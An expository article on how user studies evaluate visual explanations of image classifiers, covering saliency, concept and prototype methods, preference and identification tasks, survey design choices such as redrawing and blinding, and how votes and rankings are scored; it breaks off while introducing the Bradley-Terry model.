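# User studies of visual explanations for image classifiers: preference ranking and semantic identification

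## What visual explanations show and what people can be asked about them

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score, usually a probability, for every category on a fixed list. The category with the highest score is its answer. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran a photograph through Inception, a neural network from Google, and got 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". The guitar in the photograph was acoustic. Such a network computes its scores with millions of learned weights, and a user cannot tell from the scores or the weights why "electric guitar" ranked first.

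Explanation methods are meant to close that gap with a picture. For the guitar, a picture of the regions that raised the "electric guitar" score highlighted the fretboard, which makes the mistake easy to understand. Researchers have since published many such methods under the name explainable AI. Because the pictures are for people, one obvious test is to ask people which picture explains best, or what it shows. How useful the answers are depends on the kind of picture and on what exactly people were asked.

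### Four kinds of explanation for one photograph

Imagine a zebra standing side-on in dry grass, and a classifier that answers "zebra".

A saliency map marks the image regions that a method rates as important to that output, usually as an overlay on the photograph. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) describes two common forms. One uses a range of colours, from warm where a region counted for much to cold where it counted for little. The other highlights separate patches. On the zebra, the flank might be red. The map gives only a location, so a red flank is compatible with a classifier that responds to stripes, to strong contrast, or to the outline of a horse.

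A concept-based explanation names or shows parts or properties and gives each a weight. For the zebra, it could be a short bar chart with "stripes" at the top, "mane" some way below and "grass" near zero. The viewer learns which concepts counted, but not necessarily where they appear in the photograph. Some classifiers, such as "concept bottleneck" models, produce such a list as part of their normal working. These models first predict a set of human-readable concepts, then use a simple classifier to derive the category from them. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) includes several such models.

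A prototype explanation matches parts of the image to typical parts learned from training images. The viewer sees a box around a piece of the zebra's flank next to a piece of another zebra from the training set, often with a number for how closely the two match. An example-based explanation shows whole training images that the classifier treats as similar to the input, such as three or four other zebras. The viewer has to work out what they have in common. If one of them were a striped awning, the viewer might infer that the classifier relies on stripes.

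The boundaries between these kinds of explanation are not firm. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, sort explanations by output format into 14 categories. They give heatmaps their own category but group concepts, prototypical parts, influential training images and nearest neighbours under "prototypes". The kind of method also doesn't determine what a survey participant sees. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes a survey that compared a concept-based, a prototype and a saliency method on photographs of animals, including zebras. The available software for all three methods returned saliency maps, so participants were comparing highlighted regions in every case.

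### How five methods make their pictures

Five methods come up again and again in these surveys: Grad-CAM, LIME, RISE, ACE and ProtoPNet.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works from inside a convolutional network, a type of neural network whose layers hold grids of numbers called feature maps. Each grid registers where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. The method measures how sensitive the category's score is to each feature map in the last convolutional layer, adds the maps up in proportion to that sensitivity, and discards whatever comes out negative, since negative regions probably belong to other categories. In symbols,

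$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

where $y^c$ is the score for category $c$, $A^k$ the $k$-th feature map, $Z$ the number of cells in it, and ReLU the operation that sets negative values to zero. For two networks common at the time the result was a grid of only 14 by 14 cells. Stretched over the photograph, it becomes a soft blob.

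LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no access to the classifier's internals. It cuts the photograph into "super-pixels" (connected patches of similar pixels), greys out random selections of them, and records the classifier's score for each variant. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the score from which patches remained, counting variants close to the original more heavily. The explanation shows only the patches with the largest positive weights. Because its explanations are selections of patches, LIME cannot explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

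RISE also uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes how the method switches off random cells of a coarse grid, enlarges and shifts the grid to make a soft-edged mask, multiplies the photograph by the mask and records the score, repeating this many times. A pixel's importance is roughly the average score over the masks that left it visible, $a_i = \mathbb{E}[f(x \odot M) \mid M_i = 1]$, where $x$ is the photograph, $M$ the random mask and $f$ the classifier's score.

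ACE (Automatic Concept-based Explanations) analyses a whole category rather than a single photograph. For zebras, for example, it cuts many zebra pictures into segments and groups the segments that produce similar responses in the network. For each group, it measures how often shifting the network's internal response towards that group raises the "zebra" score. ACE can therefore identify a cluster of striped patches as an important concept without anyone having named it.

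ProtoPNet is itself a classifier. During training it learns a set of typical parts for each category, each corresponding to a patch of a training picture. It classifies a new photograph by scoring how closely its regions resemble those parts and adding up the scores, so the matches shown to people are part of the computation. These explanations still need testing, and Nauta and colleagues report Jacovi and Goldberg's view that models with built-in explanations should meet the same standards as explanations added afterwards. Because ProtoPNet is a classifier, a survey that compares it with RISE may be showing explanations of two different classifiers.

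### Five properties

People who call an explanation good can mean different things. The simplest meaning is that they prefer it to the alternatives. Researchers measure this with a preference task, in which participants choose, rank or rate explanations by how good they find them.

In a semantic identification task, participants say or select what an explanation depicts, and researchers score the replies by correctness or agreement. This measures success rather than preference, so a participant can do well with a visualisation they find ugly. In an early version, Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs that contained exactly two kinds of object, made a visualisation for one of them, and asked online workers which of the two it depicted.

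Simulatability is how well a person can predict the classifier's output after seeing explanations. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) specify that the correct answer is the model's output, even when that output is wrong. If the classifier labels a zebra as a tiger, the correct answer is "tiger". According to Kares and colleagues, people are usually asked either what percentage of the images in a category the classifier would get right or which images in a given set it would get right.

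Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with the reasons a person would give. Kazmierczak and colleagues had annotators rate whether an explanation was "consistent with how I would explain the predicted class". Their example of a failure is a saliency map that highlights a dog when the classifier predicts "cat". Anyone can see what the map highlights, but nobody would give the dog as a reason for "cat". Plausibility is close to preference, but a participant may also favour a map for its crisp edges or pleasant colours. In practice the two are probably hard to separate, because a participant who sees only the photograph and the map has little to judge by except their own idea of what a cat is.

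Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the classifier used. People can't judge it by looking at the explanation; they have to intervene, for instance by covering the highlighted region and checking whether the score falls. Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that only a complete description of the model could be completely faithful, and they settle for explanations that match the classifier's behaviour on close variants of the image.

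Terms vary across the literature. Nauta and colleagues call plausibility "coherence" and faithfulness "correctness", while Kares and colleagues call faithfulness "fidelity". Praise for a method can also shift from one property to another. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for object detection, credits the soft masks of RISE with producing smooth maps that are "more consistent with human explanation". This claim concerns plausibility, and it would also hold for a method that produced maps resembling human explanations regardless of what the classifier did.

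### The husky on the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues built a case in which a faithful explanation is implausible. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. It therefore classified a husky on snow as a wolf, and LIME's explanation of that mistake highlighted the snow.

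This map looks wrong to a viewer who expects ears and a muzzle, but it is accurate, because the classifier did use snow. A map that highlighted the husky's face would look much more plausible and would be false. The same case illustrates the other properties, though Ribeiro and colleagues did not measure them in this form. Identification depends on how the question is worded. A viewer asked what the highlighted region shows will easily answer "snow", but the same viewer asked which animal the picture explains has nothing to go on. Simulatability should be high, because anyone who understands the snow rule can predict how the classifier will label the next photograph. A viewer who had to choose between the snow map and a face map, without knowing how the classifier had been built, might well prefer the face map.

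The study measured whether explanations exposed the classifier's reliance on snow. It showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. After seeing explanations for the same ten photographs, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The change is large, but the explanations may not account for all of it, because the same students judged the same pictures twice and there was no comparison group that did so without explanations. The students also knew from their training that classifiers can rely on backgrounds. Someone who did not know that could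 have concluded that the explanation method was broken.

An odd-looking map can mean that the classifier relies on odd features or that the explanation method misrepresents a classifier that relies on ordinary ones. Nauta and colleagues, following Gilpin and others, stress that visual inspection cannot distinguish between the two. In the husky experiment, the researchers could tell which was true only because they had planted the rule themselves.

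### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim classified tests of explanations by how closely they resemble real use. Many later researchers have used this scale to describe their own studies.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real people doing the real task. If an explanation is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, doctors use it to diagnose patients and researchers examine the diagnoses. The proper baseline is how well explanations written by other humans help with the same task. This type of evaluation provides the most direct evidence available, but it is also the most expensive. Experts may do a shortened or partial version of the task.

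Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but gives them a simplified task. Lay people can do it, so samples can be larger and cost less. It is better suited to questions about explanations in general than to questions about one application. Doshi-Velez and Kim give three sample tasks. In a forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change for the output to change.

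Functionally grounded evaluation involves no participants. Researchers instead compute a proxy, such as how few features an explanation uses or how far the classifier's score drops when they delete the regions the explanation marks. Doshi-Velez and Kim think proxies are most appropriate when tests with people have already validated the general type of explanation, when a method is still immature, or when a human experiment would be unethical.

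Preference surveys belong at the middle level. The simplest is the forced choice, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call a "basic face-validity test made quantitative" because it counts only how many people find an explanation reasonable at first sight. Identification tasks are not among their examples but belong at the same level, since they also ask a simplified question of people whose real work doesn't depend on the answer. Stefanowski places his animal survey at this level too. Recruiting radiologists to choose between two heatmaps would not by itself move a survey to a higher level, because choosing heatmaps is not part of a radiologist's work.

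Studies at the same level can measure different properties. At the middle level, forced choice measures preference and forward simulation measures simulatability. The bottom level includes tests of faithfulness, but also tests that compare a map with what a human annotator marked earlier. One of these is the pointing game, which scores a hit when the hottest point of a map falls inside the outline of the object. It comes closer to measuring plausibility, although it has no participants. *RISE* (Petsiuk et al., 2018) reports both kinds of test. Its method beat existing ones on automatic causal metrics but was only competitive with them on the pointing game.

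### How often researchers ask anyone

Researchers disagree about whether explanations need testing with people at all. Nauta and colleagues collect the objections. User studies favour simple explanations that match expectations, and so penalise methods that follow the network more closely. Results rarely replicate, and crowd-work platforms pay badly. Small changes to a method's settings can also generate thousands of different explanations, more than any panel could rate. In support of testing, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, liken an explanation to a signal, which counts as received only once somebody confirms having understood it. The objection about expectations is serious for preference and plausibility questions but much weaker for forward simulation, where answers are scored against the classifier's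 own output and an explanation that matches expectations but is false should lower the participant's score.

Most papers on explainable AI do not evaluate their explanations with people. Suh and colleagues, working with a professional librarian, found 18,254 papers on the subject in the Scopus database. Of these, 253 used terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 237 of those were on topic. Some form of human study had been run in 128 of the 237 papers, which is 0.7% of the 18,254. The other 46% of the 237 had none.

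The 0.7% is best read as a lower bound, because the filter covered only titles and abstracts and so missed any paper that mentions its participants only in the body. The published search string also pairs words such as "user" and "human" with "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview", but not with "study", so it would miss an abstract that contained "a user study" and none of the other phrases. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%.

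Nauta and colleagues read the main text of 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, and found a user study in 22% of them. A third offered only hand-picked examples. The share with quantitative evaluation rose slightly over the period, while the share with a user study stayed at about 20%. The 22% figure is higher than the 0.7% mostly because it comes from a close reading of papers from selective conferences, while the 0.7% comes from a keyword search of a whole database. Both counts cover explanations of every kind of model, including those for text and tables, so neither gives a rate for image classifiers alone.

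Application-grounded work is even rarer. Of the user studies that Nauta and colleagues found, 23% involved domain experts. That is about 16 of the 312 papers, or 5%, over seven years.

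## How preference questions are built

Researchers who ask people which explanation they prefer must first choose an answer format. Participants may have to choose between two explanations, rank a whole set, pick the best few, or rate each one on a scale. A study using any of these formats can report that "people preferred method A", but the formats record different information, and some don't let participants express certain opinions.

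### Four answer formats

Suppose that Ana and Ben each look at four saliency maps, A to D, of the same photograph of a zebra. Ana finds A very good and B nearly as good, and has no use for C or D. Ben has no use for any of them. If pressed, both would put the maps in the order A, B, C, D. Their answers would look like this:

| Format | Ana's answers | Ben's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two, for all six pairs | A wins three times, B twice, C once | A wins three times, B twice, C once |
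| Full ranking | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| Pick up to two | A and B | none |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 5, 4, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Pairwise choices and rankings record which explanation a participant prefers, but not how strongly. In a forced choice, a participant who finds A barely better than B and much better than C gives the same kind of answer to both questions. Pooling answers from many participants shows how widely they agree, which is easy to mistake for how strongly they feel. If 90% choose A over B, they may all think A is only slightly better. Each pairwise question is quick because participants compare only two pictures, but a study may need many questions. Comparing $k$ methods takes $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, which is six pairs for four methods and 15 for six.

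Some researchers add a third answer for ties. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) showed 30 students two maps of the same photograph at a time and let them answer that the two were similar. Of 300 answers, 217 favoured one method and 36 the other, and the remaining 47 were presumably "similar". The preferred method received 72% of all answers, or 86% of those that favoured either method. Without the third option, the 47 undecided answers would have been counted as preferences for one method or the other. However, a "similar" answer does not show whether both maps were good or both were useless.

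Ranking four maps gives a participant's preferences for all six pairs on one screen. Unless the instructions allow ties, a participant who sees hardly any difference between the bottom two maps must still put one above the other, so the order there may be little better than random. A ranking also doesn't show how much more a participant prefers one map to the next. Someone might like the second map and reject the third, but the ranking records that gap the same way as the gap between the first and second.

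When participants are asked to pick the best few maps, Ben can reject them all, provided that the instructions allow an empty answer. Ana's answer separates the maps she likes from those she doesn't, but it doesn't record how she ranks A and B. If she had liked three maps, the limit of two would have forced her to drop one, and that map would have been recorded the same way as D.

Only a rating captures both the small gap Ana sees between A and B and Ben's low opinion of the whole set. But ratings are hard to compare between people, because one person's 3 may mean the same as another's 4. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) chose a ranking in *ShapBPT*, arguing that subjective preference is hard to measure on an absolute scale. Kazmierczak and colleagues had their annotators rate explanations instead.

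### Random pairs from six methods

For *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They ran separate surveys on classifiers for images, short text messages, sound recordings and heart traces. The image survey used photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. Each question showed one randomly drawn photograph, the classifier's predicted category, and the explanations of two randomly drawn methods. Each participant answered 15 questions, choosing the explanation of the prediction they considered better.

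Five of the six methods mark or mask the photograph itself. Grad-CAM++ refines Grad-CAM to give more compact regions. Anchor, like LIME, works with patches, and it looks for a set of them that is enough to keep the prediction the same, as in an if-then rule. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the score among the parts of the input. The fifth method, which the study labels "saliency maps", colours each pixel by how much a small change in it changes the score.

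The sixth method, ExMatchina, gives an example-based explanation. The researchers wrote it themselves because they found no ready-made software of this kind. It takes the activations $A$ that the network produces in its last convolutional layer, for the input $x$ and for every training image $t$, and computes their cosine similarity:

$$\cos\big(A(x), A(t)\big) = \frac{A(x)\cdot A(t)}{\lVert A(x)\rVert\,\lVert A(t)\rVert}$$

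ExMatchina shows the training images that activate the classifier's learned patterns in proportions closest to those for the image being explained.

Participants chose ExMatchina in 89.6% of the comparisons that offered it. Grad-CAM++ came second at 50.8%, followed by LIME at 47.7%, the plain pixel map at 39.4%, Anchor at 38.9% and SHAP at 33.7%. Each comparison had one winner and each method appeared against the others equally often, so the six rates must average 50% however good or bad participants found the explanations. The 50.8% for Grad-CAM++ therefore means only that it did about average against the other five methods.

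Jeyakumar and colleagues suggest why the other five methods did poorly. A map may highlight the sky in an image of an aeroplane because the classifier relied on the sky, while the viewer expects it to highlight the aeroplane. They call this downside "ironic", since a method can lose votes by showing what the classifier found important. The training images, by contrast, usually showed the predicted kind of object in a similar position and at a similar size. These explanations are conjectures, because the results include participants' choices but not their reasons.

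The other surveys fit the idea that visible similarity attracted votes. ExMatchina also won for heart traces (84.8%) and sound (70.9%), where the matches were often close. For text, where the nearest training messages could look unrelated to the input, its rate fell to 43.7% and LIME led with 70.4%. However, a row of ships shows that "ship" was a sensible answer for a photograph of a ship, but not which part of the ship the classifier used. A participant could reasonably call the row the better explanation because it justifies the answer. Jeyakumar and colleagues warn against calling any of the methods superior, and present the rates as a measure of what appeals to people without knowledge of machine learning.

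### A ranking of four maps

Rashid and colleagues ran their survey to test their own method, ShapBPT. It hides parts of a photograph, measures how the classifier's score changes, and divides the credit among the parts with the same game-theoretic formula as SHAP. The choice of parts is new. An existing version of SHAP repeatedly halves the picture into rectangles, while ShapBPT starts with single pixels and merges neighbouring regions of similar colour, so its parts tend to follow the outlines of objects. The survey compared ShapBPT with the rectangular version, LIME and Grad-CAM.

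The participants were 20 graduate students with a technical background in machine learning but no deep knowledge of explanation methods. Each saw four photographs, of a butterfly, a ladybug, a street sign and a bench. Next to each photograph were four coloured maps without names, which the students ranked from most to least helpful for understanding the model's prediction, giving 80 rankings in total.

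| Method | Share of first places | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| Rectangular version of SHAP | 6% | 3.24 |

A full ranking gives more information than a single favourite. Grad-CAM received more than three times as many first places as LIME, but their mean ranks are nearly equal because the students often put LIME second or third. If the survey had asked only for a favourite, LIME would have looked almost as unpopular as the rectangular version, which came last in 38 of the 80 rankings. However, the ranking can't show whether the students thought even the top-ranked explanation was good.

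ShapBPT's lead over the rectangular version is large and statistically clear, but its leads over Grad-CAM and LIME are only marginally significant. All 80 rankings also concern the same four photographs. Rashid and colleagues say in the main text that they selected the images randomly, but four is a small sample, and a method that follows outlines may do especially well on objects with sharp ones, such as a ladybug or a street sign. The researchers call the survey small and preliminary and plan a larger one.

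In conversations afterwards, students said they preferred ShapBPT because its maps were clear and crisp, with little noise and no blur. These comments describe how the maps look and don't mention anything a student learned about the classifier, even though students were told to rank the maps by how helpful they were for understanding its prediction. The paper concludes that ShapBPT gives the explanations people "actually find most useful", but the study measured perceived usefulness, as the paper says elsewhere.

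### None, one or two: a survey about animals

Zofia Frackowiak compared ACE, ProtoPNet and RISE for her 2023 master's thesis at Poznan University of Technology. Much of Stefanowski's account of how she prepared the survey concerns the pilot, a trial run with a small group before the main survey.

The pilot influenced the choice of pictures. After looking at several standard image collections, Frackowiak chose ten well-known animals that look very different from one another, including the elephant, panda, tiger, zebra and frog. Pilot participants found them easy to recognise and could judge whether particular body parts were present. This matters because a person who can't tell two species of warbler apart can't judge whether a map marks the right part of the wing.

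Familiar categories also have a drawback. Every respondent knows what a zebra looks like and can check the map against that knowledge, so the answers are likely to reflect how plausible the map seems. A pilot can help find categories that people understand, but it can't remove this problem.

In the pilot, the saliency maps from the three programs differed so much in style that participants were confused and struggled to compare them. Frackowiak therefore redrew every map in one style, with a coloured line and a more distinct highlight.

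In the final survey, respondents saw a few photographs of each animal, with up to six explanations per photograph and no method names. For each photograph they could pick none, one or two explanations as the best. The survey was sent to students and research staff at various universities, and 148 people completed it. Based on their picks, ProtoPNet received 1,045 ranking points, ACE 763 and RISE 643. ProtoPNet scored highest on most of the animals, most clearly on the zebra, panda and tiger. ACE scored highest on the bison, and the result for the elephant was nearly a tie.

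The order of the three totals is easier to interpret than the gaps between them, because Stefanowski does not state how many points each pick earned. If a first choice earned more than a second, the format was partly a ranking, since respondents had to put their two picks in order. The thesis's public repository, listed on Ecosyste.ms (an index of open-source software), may include the scoring rule.

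The number of maps shown per method also matters. The explanations on a screen came from different runs of the three methods, so one method could appear several times. A method that appears more often has more chances of being picked, although two similar maps may split the votes of the people who like them. Stefanowski doesn't say how many maps from each method were shown. He also doesn't report how often respondents picked nothing, which would have been useful because pairs and forced rankings can't provide that number.

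### Trunks and stripes

Frackowiak also asked respondents which body parts mattered most for recognising the animal in each photograph. Stefanowski considers the relationship between these answers and the explanations respondents picked the most interesting part of the survey. The score for ACE correlated most strongly with expecting to see the elephant's trunk. The score for ProtoPNet correlated with the mouth of the hippopotamus and the stripes of tigers and zebras. Stefanowski calls the correlations strong but gives no coefficients.

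People probably picked the maps that marked what they would have pointed to themselves. This would help explain why the winning method changed with the animal, because ACE may have happened to mark the trunk where ProtoPNet marked something else. The point totals would then mostly measure plausibility, since respondents could not check whether the classifier had used the trunk or the stripes.

The order of the questions may have strengthened the effect. Stefanowski describes the expected features as "previously indicated", which suggests that respondents named them before they saw the maps. Somebody who has just ticked "stripes" is likely to look for stripes. If respondents saw the maps first, a highlighted ear could lead them to think that ears are important. Researchers could measure how much the order matters by giving half the respondents one order and half the other.

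These questions about features are still useful, because a plain preference survey would have produced only the three point totals, without indicating the reasons behind them. Stefanowski recommends extra questions of this kind, partly to check the accuracy of people's answers, and advises researchers to borrow from survey research in psychology instead of using simple satisfaction questionnaires.

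### What redrawing removes

If the explanations had not been redrawn in a uniform style, Frackowiak's respondents might have voted for a colour scheme. But the look of an explanation depends partly on the method that produced it, so redrawing can remove information as well as decoration.

RISE gives every pixel an importance value, so its map fades gradually from important to unimportant regions. To turn this map into an outline, someone has to choose a cut-off. A high cut-off may leave only a small spot on the zebra's flank, while a low one may enclose the whole animal and some of the grass. The two outlines would look like different explanations even though they come from the same values, so a respondent who rejects one may be objecting to the cut-off rather than the map.

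An outline on the photograph shows where ProtoPNet found a match, but not which part of a training image it matched. With ACE, the viewer sees one region and can't tell whether the group of segments it came from represents stripes, legs or contrast. The available software had probably dropped most of this information before Frackowiak redrew anything. Either way, ProtoPNet's win is weak evidence about whether people like prototype explanations in their usual form.

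Jeyakumar and colleagues, by contrast, used each program's own display unchanged and designed one only where none existed. They also tuned each method's settings to show it at its best. Their preference rates therefore apply to each method together with its display, including colours and layout. This is useful to a developer who wants to know which existing tool users will like, but less helpful to a researcher who wants to know whether people disliked the regions SHAP selected or the way it coloured them.

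Some differences between maps remain even when they share a format. All four maps in the survey by Rashid and colleagues were colour-coded overlays, and the students still reacted to noise and blur. Sharpening the edges of Grad-CAM's maps for the survey would make the comparison fairer in one sense, but would also hide how coarse the method's grid is. The best solution would be to show the original display to one group and the redrawn version to another. If the two groups preferred different methods, the researchers would know that the drawing style had decided the result.

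Researchers must also choose which run to show, because LIME and Anchor can give a different explanation each time they run on the same photograph, as Jeyakumar and colleagues observed. If researchers show the best-looking of several runs, they are testing an explanation that a user would see only by luck. Frackowiak includes several runs, which reduces the influence of any single one but crowds the screen.

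### Hidden names and shuffled positions

Frackowiak hid the names of the methods from participants, as did Rashid and colleagues. Otherwise, a participant who has read about Grad-CAM might vote for it because they trust the name, and one who knows the researchers might vote for the researchers' own method. The second risk is greater when the people running the survey developed one of the methods, as with ShapBPT.

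A method can be recognisable even without its label. Anyone who has worked with Grad-CAM knows its soft blobs, and the blocks of the rectangular SHAP version are just as distinctive. The students who ranked ShapBPT had no in-depth knowledge of such methods, so they were less likely to recognise them. Frackowiak's respondents included people with experience of explanation methods, but the redrawing also made the methods harder to identify by their style.

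A map's position may also influence people's choices. If people tend to favour the map on the left and one method always appears there, that habit will look like a preference for the method. Rashid and colleagues changed the positions of the maps from one photograph to the next. With four photographs and four methods, they could have put every method in every position exactly once, but they do not report whether they did. A new random order for each participant and photograph would spread the effect of any such habit roughly evenly across the methods, without a planned arrangement. It would also prevent a method from always having the same position for a given photograph, such as ShapBPT always coming first for the ladybug.

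Jeyakumar and colleagues drew the photograph and the two methods at random for each question. This also protects against a method gaining an unfair advantage by being paired with weak rivals or shown on easy pictures more often than the others. Stefanowski does not mention any shuffling in Frackowiak's survey. Order matters there because a respondent who sees six maps and can pick only two may choose the first two that look acceptable and move on.

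### What "better" refers to

The wording of a preference question can matter as much as its format. Bordt and colleagues gave participants the name of the object in the photograph, for example "Horse", and asked, "Which of the two images better highlights the object?" This question is about location, so participants can answer it without knowing that a classifier exists, and the researchers told them nothing about explanations. People are likely to understand such a clear question in the same way and to answer it quickly. Participants made all 50 decisions in less than five minutes, an average of under six seconds each.

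The maps came from two closely related methods. One shows the gradient, which measures how strongly the score responds to a small change in each pixel. The other, Input × Gradient, multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. Participants preferred Input × Gradient by 217 to 36. But because this method multiplies by the photograph itself, the horse's shape can appear in the map even if it had little influence on the classifier. A question about highlighting the object would favour such a map.

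The same students also compared maps of handwritten digits and chose the more "structured" image. One of these tasks split each map into a component for changes that would leave the digit looking like a natural digit and a component for changes that would not. Participants called the first component more structured in 580 of 600 answers and the second in none.

From these results, Bordt and colleagues conclude that people find such maps "more structured and explanatory". The answers support "structured", but the researchers had not asked participants whether a map explained anything. They themselves argue that a random pattern can look structured if it follows the natural variations of the digits, yet have no connection to the classifier. They therefore treat this kind of structure as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation.

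For the husky on the snow, the question about highlighting the object would favor a map of the dog over the accurate map of the snow. Jeyakumar and colleagues asked for the "better explanation", and Rashid and colleagues asked for the "most helpful" map. Both wordings allow a participant to choose the snow, but neither specifies what the map is for. Someone who wants to confirm that the picture contains a ladybug may find a tight outline of the insect most helpful, while someone who suspects that the classifier relies on green leaves needs a map that would reveal the leaves. If the two rank the maps differently, the reason may be their different purposes rather than a disagreement about the maps.

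Even when its purpose is settled, a saliency map can be used to answer several questions about one prediction. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts these questions in two ways. The first is by whether the explanation involves an alternative. "Why husky?" is pointwise because it has no alternative, while "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" is contrastive. The second is by how broad the category is. "Why husky?" is about a single class, while "Why dog?" is about a group of classes. The two distinctions can be combined, as in "Why car and not truck?", and some questions mix a single class with a group, such as "Why husky and not other dogs?"

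The right region to highlight depends on which question a person has in mind. A map of fur texture could explain why the classifier predicted husky instead of shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why it predicted dog instead of cat. Elisha and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a sports car, using one network and variants of Grad-CAM to produce separate maps for "Why sports car?", "Why sports car and not convertible?" and "Why sports car and not other cars?" If a survey showed all three maps and asked which was "best", participants would have to guess which of these questions it meant.

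This ambiguity does not necessarily change how methods rank. Elisha and colleagues scored five methods on four kinds of question by hiding the pixels each map marked as important and measuring how the classifier's probabilities changed. For one common network and photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection, the five methods ranked in the same order on all four. But the researchers had adapted the maps to each question, whereas the usual survey offers only the pointwise map. A participant who is thinking of an alternative will mark that map down for omitting a comparison it was not designed to show.

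This can easily happen even with Frackowiak's ten animal categories, which were chosen to be very different. Stripes answer "Why tiger and not lion?" well but "Why tiger and not zebra?" poorly.

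## How choices and ranks become scores

A preference survey produces hundreds of separate answers, such as "this map over that one" or "these four in this order". To report that people preferred a method, researchers have to turn these answers into one score per method and judge whether the differences between scores could be due to chance. Both steps rest on assumptions, and changing one assumption can reverse a result.

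### Selection rates and points

For paired choices, the simplest score is the selection rate:

$$\text{selection rate}_i = \frac{\text{comparisons in which participants chose } i}{\text{comparisons that offered } i}$$

Two selection rates are comparable only if both methods were tested against the same rivals equally often, on equally difficult photographs. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommends splitting ties evenly between the two competitors, because a tie is evidence that they are equal. In the survey by Bordt and colleagues, evenly splitting the 47 answers that favoured neither method gives the winner 80%, compared with 72% and 86% under the other two ways of counting. *Discrete Subgraph Sampling for Interpretable Graph based Visual Question Answering* (2024) had 60 people compare explanations for a system that answers questions about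 pictures, and gave each tie a sixth of the normal weight.

When participants pick the best few maps from a screen, researchers usually award points. If $n_{ir}$ is the number of times people made a map from method $i$ their $r$-th pick, and $w_r$ is the number of points for such a pick, then

$$\text{points per showing}_i = \frac{\sum_r w_r\, n_{ir}}{\text{maps from method } i \text{ shown}}$$

Weighted scoring assumes that the weights reflect how much more a first pick means than a second, which nobody has measured. Suppose method X gets 30 first picks and 10 second picks, while Y gets 20 and 35. Y wins 75 to 70 if a first pick earns two points and a second earns one, but X wins 100 to 95 if a first pick earns three points instead.

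The division in the formula is easy to forget. Imagine that 100 people each see one screen of six maps and may pick two, with every pick worth one point:

| Method | Maps per screen | Maps shown | Points | Points per map shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 300 | 84 | 0.28 |
| B | 2 | 200 | 66 | 0.33 |
| C | 1 | 100 | 45 | 0.45 |

A has the most raw points and C the fewest, but dividing points by the number of maps shown reverses the order. In Frackowiak's animal survey, ProtoPNet received about 1.6 times as many points as RISE, so the two methods would have equal points per map if ProtoPNet's maps had appeared 1.6 times as often as RISE's. Dividing by maps shown doesn't correct for votes split between similar maps. Showing each method exactly once per screen avoids both unequal exposure and vote splitting.

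### Mean ranks

With full rankings, the usual score is the mean rank, a method's average position over all $N$ rankings:

$$\bar R_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_{ni}$$

where $r_{ni}$ is the position of method $i$ in ranking $n$. Averaging treats all steps as equal, so a move from fourth place to third counts as much as a move from second to first.

A mean rank can be converted into something like a selection rate. A map in position $r$ out of $k$ ranks above $k-r$ of the other $k-1$ maps, so with a mean rank of $\bar R_i$ it ranks above an average share of $(k-\bar R_i)/(k-1)$ of them. In the survey by Rashid and colleagues, LIME's mean rank of 2.56 among four maps converts to 48.0%. LIME's selection rate in the image survey by Jeyakumar and colleagues was 47.7%.

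The match is a coincidence, since LIME was compared with different methods in the two surveys. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, a review of the statistics of such choices, points out that comparisons have no absolute zero. Researchers can therefore combine two studies only if they share at least one item. LIME may not count as a shared item here, because the two teams used different photographs, different participants and different algorithms to cut the photographs into patches.

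### The Bradley-Terry model

Some scores take account of a method's rivals. The most common is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each method a positive number $\pi_i$, its strength, and sets the probability that a participant chooses $i$ over $j$ at

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

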